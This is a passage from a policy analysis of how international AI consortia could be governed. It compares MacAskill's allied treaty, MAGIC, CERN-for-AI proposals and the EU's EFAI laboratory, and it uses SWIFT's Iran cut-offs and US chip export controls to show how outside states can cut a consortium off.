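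Another possibility is to use secure chips that decrypt the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip, and only while enough founders give permission. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes hardware mechanisms as largely unproven for related tasks, such as giving outsiders private access to models and checking how people use computing power. A government that had seized the building could also take its time trying to break the chips open, as the host of a sealed uranium centrifuge could.

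The location of the machines may protect members better than the encryption. A partner with a working data centre on its own soil could keep a running copy after a quarrel, as MacAskill fears the United States might. That would be more than any of Anthropic's foreign customers had in June 2026. But the draft treaty does not guarantee each founder a data centre. It allows the non-American half to be in a single country, so a small founder might have only its part of the key, which opens nothing by itself. The draft also has no terms for leaving.

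American export controls could disrupt the system even without a seizure. The draft has no clause on them, and the company running the system would probably be American. A letter like the one Anthropic received might bar the company's engineers from maintaining foreign data centres or sending them new models. The treaty would need to rule this out explicitly, and the US government would have to honour it.

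### Leaks, power and bureaucracy

More members mean more people who could leak or steal the technology, as A. Q. Khan did with Urenco's centrifuge designs. The project could reduce this risk by sharing services and profits more widely than the technology, and by having governments protect the data centres. Belfield, who proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, expects it to be more secure than leaving the work to companies. He noted in September 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels set by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not a capable state.

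State protection might therefore more than offset the added risk of theft from having more members. But changes that make members less dependent, such as giving each country a working copy, would also give thieves more places to steal from. The small founders and the American security services would probably disagree about whether members' independence matters more than limiting the number of copies.

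The objection MacAskill takes most seriously is that the plan would concentrate power. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host told him that some readers found the plan dystopian because the United States would lead a single project and eliminate its competitors. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension", but he thought the likely alternative to a coalition was an American government project, which would be worse. In his view, any one democracy might turn authoritarian while building superintelligence, but five were unlikely to do so together. The partners would also want the AI's constitution to forbid it from helping anyone stage a coup.

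That argument depends on the treaty's voting rule. An American president could not write the constitution without five allies under the six-founder rule, but might be able to write it alone under the appendix rule. Forethought also acknowledges that a coalition would be harder for other countries to restrain than a single government, because threats of war or a chip embargo would work less well against an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises a related concern about a global project.

 
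That 2026 paper warns that a successful project could become powerful in comparison with any single state that had signed up to it.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was "more agnostic and confused" about how a coalition compares with private companies under regulation. The answer depends partly on whether one company would become far more capable than the others. If several companies remained similarly capable, customers could switch between them, and a single international project would remove that choice.

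Shared control could also make the project slow or incompetent, which would be serious if a competitor overtook it or its managers missed a safety problem. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that other countries would influence only a few major decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day. This would probably work, as it did for early Intelsat, but it would protect the partners only on those decisions.

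### Whether the United States would join

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and guaranteed priority access to chips. MacAskill also thinks that some of the best American researchers would be more willing to work for an international project than for their own government alone. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, as European governments did when they created Airbus because they feared an American monopoly in airliners.

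He argues that these threats may not have to be very credible, because the design requires so little of the United States. But the same terms that make the plan easy for Washington to accept leave the partners with less protection.

American leaders who thought AI was only as important as electricity would care mostly about sharing the cost. Leaders who expected AI to improve itself explosively might give up far more for allied help, and MacAskill thinks they would be more likely to agree to a joint project. But they would also have the strongest reason to keep the result for themselves. Belfield suggests starting with a small pilot project that governments would expand only if it went well. That would let the partners test American promises before much depended on them, though MacAskill fears they may not have time for it.

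### MAGIC, a single exclusive project

An earlier proposal was less generous to the leading state. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, called for a single highly secure institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training models above a certain size and make cloud computing companies enforce the ban. *Taking control* (2023) recommended the same institution alongside a worldwide cap on computing power.

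MAGIC's suggested limit was 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft and well below what GPT-4 had used. MacAskill wants very large training runs to keep the project ahead, whereas MAGIC would first build models no more capable than existing ones, and build more capable ones only after showing that these were safe.

MAGIC would be based in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. This deals with the problem of an American host state better than MacAskill's design does. But members would depend on a single site that they could not all inspect freely, because most of them would have no access to the most sensitive research. They would share in discoveries such as new medicines, and later in the profits, without learning how to build the AI.

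Hausenloy and colleagues set aside how to get governments to agree to the ban. MacAskill thought this problem had to be addressed from the start, so he gave the United States 52 percent.

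## "CERN for AI" and the European Future AI Initiative

Unlike MacAskill's design, most plans for a "CERN for AI" leave out the United States. No dominant partner could then outvote the members, but they would have to do without the leading American companies. On 2 December 2026, seven European governments launched a shared research laboratory without the United States, called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

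### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when none could afford particle accelerators to match the American ones. An accelerator makes particles collide at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what the collisions produce. CERN now has about two dozen members. Each has one vote on the governing council, and most decisions need a simple majority. Members pay according to their national income. Germany provides about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. Intelsat instead gave members votes roughly in proportion to their share of the capital.

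Large states can tolerate losing votes at CERN because the consequences for them are small. The council decides which machine to build next, and that choice does not affect a country's telephone service or power supply.

The council appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory with CERN's own staff. France and Switzerland are both host states, because the largest accelerator sits in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel that crosses their border. Neither government could run the accelerator by seizing only the part on its own territory, whereas a government that seized a data centre would have a complete working machine.

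The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN's best-known by-product, the World Wide Web, began in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information, and CERN later gave the software away. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) cites the web as a success of joint research, but also complains that the EU largely failed to profit from the internet. Both points are true. Open results help anyone who can use them, and American companies were better placed to turn the web into businesses. Europe could likewise profit little from an AI laboratory of its own that published everything.

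States commit to funding CERN for at least seven years and may then withdraw, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind that plan. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. A departing member cannot take any of the accelerator with it, but it keeps its trained physicists and can still read everything the laboratory publishes.

Publishing its results also limited the damage when CERN broke with Russia. Russia was never a member, but its institutes had worked with CERN for decades and built parts of its accelerator and detectors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council decided to let the cooperation agreement lapse, and it ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in the experiments, and the equipment those institutes had contributed stayed at CERN. But Russian physicists can still read CERN's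 papers, and nothing in Russian daily life depended on the laboratory.

The main weakness of CERN as a model for AI is that it produces knowledge, whereas a frontier model provides a service that a hospital or a bank may use every hour. CERN planned to shut down its largest accelerator for about four years from mid-2026 to upgrade it. Physicists can wait that long, but few organisations that had built their work around an AI model could. CERN's history therefore gives little evidence about whether members would keep their commitments to one another when sharing something they couldn't do without.

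CERN gives better evidence that a consortium can overtake the leading state. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger accelerator that was under construction in Texas, and many American physicists now do their experiments at CERN. But Europe needed about forty years to take the lead, and did so partly because the Americans stopped, which American AI companies show no sign of doing.

### Four projects with one name

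People who call for a "CERN for AI" may want any of four different institutions: a safety laboratory, a European competitor to the American companies, shared computing power for scientists, or a pool that gives poorer countries access to AI.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed the safety laboratory under the name "AI Safety Project". It would give researchers from many countries the computing power and access to leading models that safety work requires. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models, and that the companies might refuse to share the models for security reasons. CERN's practice of publishing its results suits safety research, because a method for preventing accidents does more good when everybody has it. But the project would leave its members as dependent as before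 on whoever sold them AI.

In 2021 the German AI Association, an industry group, warned about dependence on American models, and its spokesman Jörg Bienert said Europe needed its own CERN for AI, The Decoder reported. The Centre for Future Generations has since developed the idea in the most detail, first in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, and then in the 2025 blueprint. Juijn and colleagues noted that other proposals of this type would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion.

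In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a planned group of "AI gigafactories" to a CERN for AI. These are very large data centres that private firms would lead and governments would help to fund, and the Commission wants researchers, companies and public bodies to have access to them. In July 2026 it opened bidding for seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped for another €20 billion from investors. Only about €1 billion of this was firmly committed at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

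In November 2025, the Commission launched a smaller scheme for scientists called RAISE, a "virtual institute" with €107 million for a pilot phase (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). The Commission also announced €600 million to buy time on the gigafactories for researchers.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two founders of the European research network CLAIRE, object that the Commission uses the CERN name for plans that fall far short of what the name implies. A gigafactory would rent out machines, whereas CERN also chooses what to investigate, employs the engineers who build the instruments and brings thousands of researchers together in one place. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki similarly complained that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities.

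The idea of a pool for poorer countries also comes from Ho and colleagues, who called it the "Frontier AI Collaborative". Governments, companies and charities would jointly build or buy advanced models and pass them on to countries that could not otherwise afford them, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines. Ho and colleagues warned that a country needs reliable electricity, internet connections and trained staff before it can make much use of a model. Wider distribution would also help people who wanted to misuse the models.

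The United Nations later took up the idea. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to which donors could give computing time and models as well as money. In February 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion. At the prices in the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 report, that would pay for a data centre with roughly 40,000 AI chips, less than half the size of one European gigafactory. More than a hundred countries would share it. Recipients would have access only as long as donors kept giving, whereas poor countries in Intelsat owned a share and could claim seats on the board.

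Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a single civilian project, larger than any of these, that pools the resources of many countries and companies. He has also pointed out that detailed plans for a CERN for AI are missing. The 2025 blueprint, on which he commented, fills part of that gap but leaves some of the hardest questions, including the voting thresholds, to the founding members.

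### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

Juijn and colleagues estimated that a European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. In 2024 the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly of older types.

The detailed estimate came to €31.5 billion. The superchips would cost €13 billion, the equipment to connect them €5 billion, and the buildings and cooling €6.5 billion. Three thousand staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would cost another €4.5 billion. Electricity would take €1.5 billion and other running costs €1 billion.

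The electricity figure looks wrong, but the error hardly affects the project's total cost. At the assumed price of seven cents per kilowatt-hour, three years' supply would cost about €0.9 billion. Even at three times that price, the whole project would cost less than €33 billion.

The larger problem is timing, because Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips to match the leading companies by 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a laboratory that opened two years late would need about twelve times the budget (3.5 × 3.5) to hold the same position.

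Most of the chips would have to be close together, because chips training a model together exchange data constantly, and distance slows them down. Juijn and colleagues therefore allowed for no more than five sites, plus a single centre for the researchers. They expected governments to prefer a site in every participating country and thought this would waste much of the money.

The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes, each on a less popular approach to building trustworthy AI, rather than try to beat the American companies with their own methods. One programme might combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. Another might look for mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. The researchers would still train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly to learn how. According to the blueprint, the institution should eventually be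 able to work on the most advanced systems in the world, even if it doesn't start there.

Under this strategy, Europe would accept that it is behind and gamble on a change of method. If one of the neglected approaches turned out to be better, the companies' experience with current methods would matter less. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that made very capable models with comparatively modest resources. Juijn and colleagues, however, expect almost any successful method to need enormous computing power eventually. The Americans already have that power, and could adopt a European discovery as soon as it was published.

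#### Legal form and votes

The centre recommends a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, an EU body that governments and companies can fund together. A treaty organisation like the original CERN would take years to negotiate, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking can also pay salaries that compete with those in industry, but it does not have to. EuroHPC restricted its own hiring terms, and the EU's auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff.

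Each member state would have a political representative on the governing board. The blueprint suggests weighting votes partly by investment, requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions, and perhaps giving the Commission a seat to break ties. This voting system is closer to Intelsat's than to CERN's. The board would appoint the executive director and decide on new members and the release of important models, but would stay out of daily management. Companies could advise and invest but would have no role in governance.

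The founders would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada. But a Joint Undertaking belongs to the EU's legal system, and countries outside the EU usually take part through agreements on EU research programmes. The EU can use those agreements as leverage in other disputes. In 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty with the EU, which then shut Switzerland out of most of its main research programme for several years. Britain had already lost its role in Galileo's secure service. A founder outside the EU would want the laboratory's own statutes to set out its rights, including what it would keep after a dispute.

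#### Who would get the models

The plan divides members and research into tiers. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would get cloud services and research that raised no security concerns. An in-house team would handle sensitive projects, and universities and companies across Europe would share the rest. The board could suspend or expel a member that, for example, passed technology to outsiders.

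The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and give customers only remote access.

These rules make sense as protection against misuse, but they would make users more dependent as the models improved. A French hospital could keep its own copy of a modest model indefinitely, but it would need the laboratory's continued permission to use the most powerful one, just as Anthropic's customers needed Anthropic's permission. Unlike those customers, the hospital would have a government with a vote on that permission. Whether the vote was enough to protect the hospital's access would depend on France's share of the votes and on which country's police could enter the data centre.

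Sharing profits would be easier than sharing control. Reddel and Pataki suggest paying dividends to participating countries and companies, as Intelsat did, and giving them access to data and research. Dividends would partly repay the members' investment, but would not help a ministry whose AI service had stopped.

### What the seven governments launched

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started EFAI with the European Commission. The official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that would take too long to attract venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Benchmark.pl's *Europa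 chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on its advisory committee.

EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, about as much as CERN's members pay in a year. Private partners have committed €800 million over the next five years, or €160 million a year. They include AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. If all the private money went to salaries at the levels in the 2024 plan, it would employ about 320 people.

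The seven governments also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time on publicly owned GPUs, the chips most often used for AI, for five years. This equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously (100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). At a plausible rental price of €2 per GPU per hour, the time is worth €200 million a year, so it may be a larger contribution than the private partners' money.

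| Project | Money | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | More than €1 billion to start | About 11,400, running all year |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About €4.3 billion on average | At least 100,000 |
| Centre for Future Generations plan, 2024 | €30–35 billion over three years | About 400,000 |
| American technology companies | About €600 billion a year | Microsoft alone aimed for 1.8 million by the end of 2024 |

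EFAI would have about a thirty-fifth of the chips in the 2024 plan and about a ninth of those in one gigafactory. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts the big American companies' spending at twenty times the €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise, or about €600 billion a year, though not all of it goes on AI. At that rate, the companies spend the equivalent of EFAI's first €1 billion in less than fifteen hours.

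Operations give a better idea than chips of what EFAI could train. Suppose each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good chip of recent years. In 100 million hours the machines would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^26

That is roughly eighteen times the computing used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but only about a third of the 10^27 operations that MacAskill's treaty would allow without permission. EFAI could use a whole year's allowance on one model and still stay below that limit. Newer chips would do more computing per hour, but the companies will have them too.

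### Votes and access in EFAI

The governments want to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes this as a way for several EU countries to start joint digital projects faster and more simply. EFAI still needed approval when it launched, and the Commission has promised to speed up the process. Members therefore have no legal right to vote or to access yet.

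Under the EU's rules for EDICs, companies may become members, but the states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. AMD and Schwarz Digits therefore could not take control, even though private partners have promised most of the starting money. Each consortium decides in its own statutes how to divide the states' votes. One vote for each of the seven states, as CERN gives its members, would suit Luxembourg, while votes by contribution would favour whichever governments provided the most money and computer time, most likely Germany and France.

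If EFAI relies on computing time that governments provide on public machines, each host state can in practice withdraw access to the machines on its territory. A member that left would keep its machines and leave the others with a smaller laboratory. Threatening to leave could therefore give a large member far more influence than it did in Intelsat, perhaps more than smaller members would be comfortable with.

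Contractual rights of access matter less while EFAI keeps its promise to practise open science, because members don't need them to read a published paper and nobody can take back downloaded model weights. This openness would protect users better than most of the arrangements for satellites or uranium, and it would protect countries outside EFAI as well as it protects members. But the laboratory could keep everything open only while its models were fairly safe to release. If it built a model as good at finding security flaws as Mythos 5, the members would have to decide who could use it, and they have not yet written the rules for that decision.

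### Whether EFAI aims at the frontier

Telecompaper reports that EFAI will work on frontier models. The official announcement promises breakthroughs "beyond large language models", the type of system behind Fable 5 and its competitors. It also lists new start-ups and the retention of talented researchers among EFAI's aims. A laboratory could achieve everything in the announcement without building one of the most capable models of its time.

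France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a bolder project, the European Frontier AI Initiative, to launch in the first quarter of 2026. It was to develop models that "push the frontiers of AI" and to be the best-funded non-profit effort of its kind in the world. EFAI is probably the same project with "Frontier" changed to "Future", since it has the same main sponsors, non-profit form and initials. If so, it launched about nine months late.

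*EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that Bertuzzi saw in February, which listed several possible research priorities. They included AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves; reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward; robotics; and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. Funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

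These are sensible subjects, but American companies already train their models with reinforcement learning and sell agents. EFAI would have more of an advantage in work that companies avoid because it earns nothing for years, and the announcement describes such work as EFAI's purpose. World models may be the best candidate on the list, though well-funded companies are working on those too.

EFAI also has a reason to stay small at first. Nobody knows which new method will succeed, and a few hundred good researchers with 11,400 chips can test many ideas that a university could not afford to try. If one worked, a company or a gigafactory could develop it at larger scale. The earlier initiative planned to hand over its successes in this way once private investors were ready to fund them.

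At that handover, Europe could lose what it had paid for. Juijn and colleagues observed in 2024 that American investors had provided most of the funding for Mistral, the leading French AI company. They also listed three AI start-ups that had effectively lost their independence when Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired their staff. More than 13 percent of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe later work in the United States. A company that grew out of EFAI could move there too unless its investors and customers were mostly European. The governments could attach conditions to its licences, but strict conditions might drive away the private money the plan depends on.

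EFAI therefore offers its members little protection against another cut-off like the one in June 2026. In the near term they would have to use existing alternatives, such as Mistral, which McNeil says has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. The Commission told the European Parliament in June that European businesses and public authorities would continue to rely on American AI providers. Over perhaps ten years, EFAI could give its members people who know how to build advanced AI and a reason for those people to stay. Without them, a European government that raised €30 billion would have trouble spending it well.

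The laboratory would still need hardware from abroad. Finland, one of the seven founders, is due to host the public supercomputer LUMI-AI from the second half of 2027. HotHardware's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* reports that the American company AMD will supply both the machine's AI chips and its ordinary processors. A laboratory without an American vote may therefore still depend on American export licences.

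## How an outside state can cut off a consortium: SWIFT and AI chips

The United States can put pressure even on a consortium in which it has few votes. The best-documented case is SWIFT, a consortium that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT is a Belgian company, and American banks can fill at most two of its 25 board seats. In 2018 SWIFT nevertheless cut off Iranian banks after an American threat, although the European Union opposed the cutoff.

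### A cooperative owned by banks

A group of banks founded SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, in 1973 to replace telex. It carries messages between banks in a standard format but doesn't hold or move money. A bank in Lagos that wants a bank in Frankfurt to pay a supplier sends an instruction over SWIFT, and the banks then settle through accounts they hold with each other or with a third bank. SWIFT has more than 11,000 users in over 200 countries, and about 2,400 of those users are also shareholders.

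The more a country's banks use SWIFT's network, the more shares and directors they get. Under SWIFT's published rules, shareholders in each of the six countries with the most shares can propose two directors. Those in each of the next ten can propose one, and those in all the remaining countries can propose up to three between them. No country has a majority like the one COMSAT held in early Intelsat.

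Central banks from eleven rich countries and the European Central Bank supervise SWIFT, led by the National Bank of Belgium. Since 2012 a wider forum has also included the central banks of China, India and Russia. The forum shares information but has no power over who may use the network.

### American access to the messages

SWIFT used to store every message in two data centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so even a payment order from Madrid to Milan was also stored in the United States. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing records from the American centre to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT maintains that American law required it to comply, though it negotiated safeguards on how the Treasury used the data.

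The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006. That September the data protection commission of Belgium, SWIFT's host state, found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying, according to The Register's *US violated world's privacy with secret SWIFT checks* (2006). SWIFT (2008) reported that the commission reversed itself after a longer review, finding that the company had respected Belgian law and had been obliged to obey the subpoenas. The commission thus accepted that storing data in a second country meant obeying that country too.

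SWIFT then changed where it stored the data, which gave the Europeans a chance to set conditions on American access. Since early 2010, messages between European banks have stayed in its European centres, according to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, so the Treasury could no longer get them with a subpoena and needed an agreement with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first version that February, and a revised one took effect in August. It lets American officials request data held in Europe but leaves out ordinary euro payments within Europe.

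### Iran's banks in 2012 and 2018

By early 2012 the United States and the EU wanted to put financial pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. More than 40 Iranian banks and other institutions used SWIFT, DW reported, and some were shareholders. On 2 February the US Senate's banking committee unanimously approved a new sanctions bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Readies Its Cudgel* (2012). Solomon and Entous, in *Banking Hub Adds to Pressure on Iran*, reported that the bill could lead to sanctions on SWIFT's directors and owners if SWIFT kept serving Iran's central bank.

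About two weeks later, SWIFT announced that it was ready to disconnect Iranian banks, but only once EU legislation was clear. On 15 March, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of financial messaging to Iranian institutions on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them two days later. SWIFT (2012) quoted its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, as saying that the EU decision "forces Swift to take action".

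FDD (2018), a Washington research group that campaigned for tougher sanctions on Iran, credits the senators with forcing SWIFT to act. It says they ignored the Obama administration's warning that SWIFT might cooperate less in tracing terrorists' money. The timing supports part of this, since SWIFT did not announce that it was ready to disconnect the banks until after the committee's vote. The American threat probably hastened the decision, but SWIFT still waited for a European law, which needed the agreement of every EU government, and those governments had their own reasons to put pressure on Iran.

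Congress passed its own law that August, after SWIFT had disconnected the banks. The law allowed the president to punish a messaging company that kept serving the listed banks, but *Title 22* of the US Code exempts a company that had already cut them off because its own country's law required it. SWIFT was therefore safe as long as European and American policy matched. In January 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme, the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them.

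The two policies diverged in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. The EU wanted to preserve the agreement and had a "blocking statute", a law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. SWIFT could no longer rely on the exception, because no European law required it to drop the banks. On 2 November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told reporters that SWIFT must disconnect any Iranian bank the United States listed "as soon as technologically feasible", or face sanctions itself (Pompeo and Mnuchin, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018).

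SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks on 5 November, the day the sanctions took effect. In a statement quoted by Inquirer Business' *US sanctions* (2018), it called the step "regrettable" and cited the stability and integrity of the global financial system, not the American threat, as the reason. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) noted that the EU had tried to use its blocking statute to stop SWIFT from complying, so it would have been unwise for SWIFT to admit that it was obeying Washington.

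EU law required the 2012 disconnection, while the 2018 one went against EU policy and is very hard to explain without the American threat. In 2018, SWIFT risked a fine in Belgium if it broke the blocking statute. Defying the Treasury was much riskier, because it could have cut SWIFT off from American business and exposed the banks on its board, most of which needed dollars every day. Mnuchin did not have to win a vote in SWIFT, because its owners had more at stake in their other business than in the consortium.

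The host's law can also force a consortium to cut off users. In 2022 and again in 2025, EU regulations required SWIFT to disconnect Russian banks, even though Russia's central bank belonged to the forum that discusses SWIFT's supervision.

### Weaponised interdependence and its critics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made SWIFT a main example in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that international networks tend to develop a few central hubs, because new users prefer to join the hubs that most others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic, as the Treasury did with its subpoenas. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

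To have this power, a state needs laws and officials able to use the hub, as well as the right geography. In 2018 the EU had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no penalty strong enough to protect SWIFT, while the US Treasury had an office with long experience of imposing sanctions.

Critics doubt that cutting off access achieves as much as the theory might suggest. Daniel Drezner, another American political scientist, argued in *The United States of Sanctions* (2021) that Washington uses sanctions too readily and that they often fail to win concessions. Iran's record supports both sides. Iran negotiated after 2012, when it also faced a European oil embargo, but enriched more uranium after 2018 than before.

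Another criticism is that each cut-off gives other countries a reason to build alternatives outside US control. Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary, gave a similar warning in 2016. Russia and China have since expanded their own payment-messaging systems, but Europe's attempt had little success. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. Mnuchin had predicted that such a scheme would carry no significant business, and INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

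The critics are probably right that cutting off access is a poor way to change a government's policy, and that using this power weakens it over time. These limits matter less to users who lose the service. Iranian importers had to find another way to pay after 2018, even though their government refused to give in.

### The firms behind an AI chip

AI chip production is concentrated in a few firms because it takes rare skills and enormous investment, a different reason than for bank messaging. A single factory often costs more than $10 billion, according to Atlas Institute (2025). A consortium without American members would need most of the firms below, directly or through its suppliers.

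| Country | Firms | What they supply | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD | AI chips and the software that runs them | Huawei in China |
| United States | Synopsys, Cadence | Software for designing chips | A Siemens subsidiary, also with American roots |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers on a chip | Japanese firms, for some steps |
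| Netherlands | ASML | Machines that print the finest patterns | None |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Samsung, for part of the demand |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Fast memory that sits beside the processor | Micron, an American firm |

Even if Europeans designed their own chip, they would still need American design software, a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines, and Korean memory. Japan's Noetra project, which 44 companies and organisations have funded to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips instead of designing its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the project will therefore remain exposed to American law.

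### American law in a Taiwanese factory

Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States, but American officials can still control where they go. One rule covers foreign products that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent by value. The foreign direct product rule is more powerful. It can require an American licence for a product made abroad with the help of American technology, software or machinery, even if the product contains no American parts.

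The rule applies only to the kinds of product that the Commerce Department specifies, and the department must also specify which countries or customers need a licence. Officials can change those lists by regulation, without a new law from Congress.

They did so in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, and no American company was party to the sales. But TSMC relied on American machines and had American customers to protect, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and made its last shipments in September. Huawei's phone business shrank badly over the next three years, before the company returned in 2023 with an advanced phone chip made in China.

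Allied governments sometimes do the blocking themselves. ASML has never sold its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew a licence in 2019. Similarly, a European law required the SWIFT cut-off of 2012 after pressure from Washington.

US rules on chip sales to friendly countries have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with exemptions for 18 allies. Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were exempt, but Poland and Luxembourg were not, so the seven governments that founded the European laboratory would have faced two sets of rules. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their* (2025) noted that India, Singapore and Malaysia would also have faced caps. The Trump administration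 dropped the plan in May 2025, before it took effect. Washington also required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and later reversed the decision.

By September 2026 allies could plan large purchases such as Noetra's, but the US foreign direct product rules still applied to some chipmaking equipment. Brookings listed threats Washington might make if middle powers, meaning states with substantial resources that are well behind the United States and China in AI, organised without it. These included licence conditions on advanced chips and tighter limits in cloud contracts. An allied consortium's main risk is therefore that the rules will change after it has spent its money.

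### What would stop, and when

An order from the American government could cut off hosted models within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. It could cut off rented computing almost as quickly if the provider were American, even if the machines were in Frankfurt, because the provider's staff control the accounts. Microsoft did something similar in July 2025 when it suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under EU sanctions. Nayara went to court and got the services back after about a week. A consortium that rented its machines from an American company might have to wait much longer if the company were following an order from its own government.

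Machines that the consortium owned would keep running but gradually deteriorate. It would lose access to new chips first, then run short of spare parts, and eventually miss software updates that fix security flaws or support new kinds of model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an idea of how quickly hardware fails. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a different chip, that would come to about 9 percent of them a year:

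220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

Many faulty chips work again after a restart, so the real loss would be lower than 9 percent a year. Even at that rate, a laboratory that started with 11,400 chips and made no repairs would have about 8,600 after three years. Falling behind frontier models would hurt the laboratory sooner than breakdowns would, because the cost of keeping up rises quickly.

After a cutoff, the consortium could still use its remaining chips to run the model weights it already held and any published models it had downloaded, including Chinese ones. A hospital could keep using the same model to summarise patients' notes for years, but a cybersecurity agency would struggle within months against attackers using newer models.

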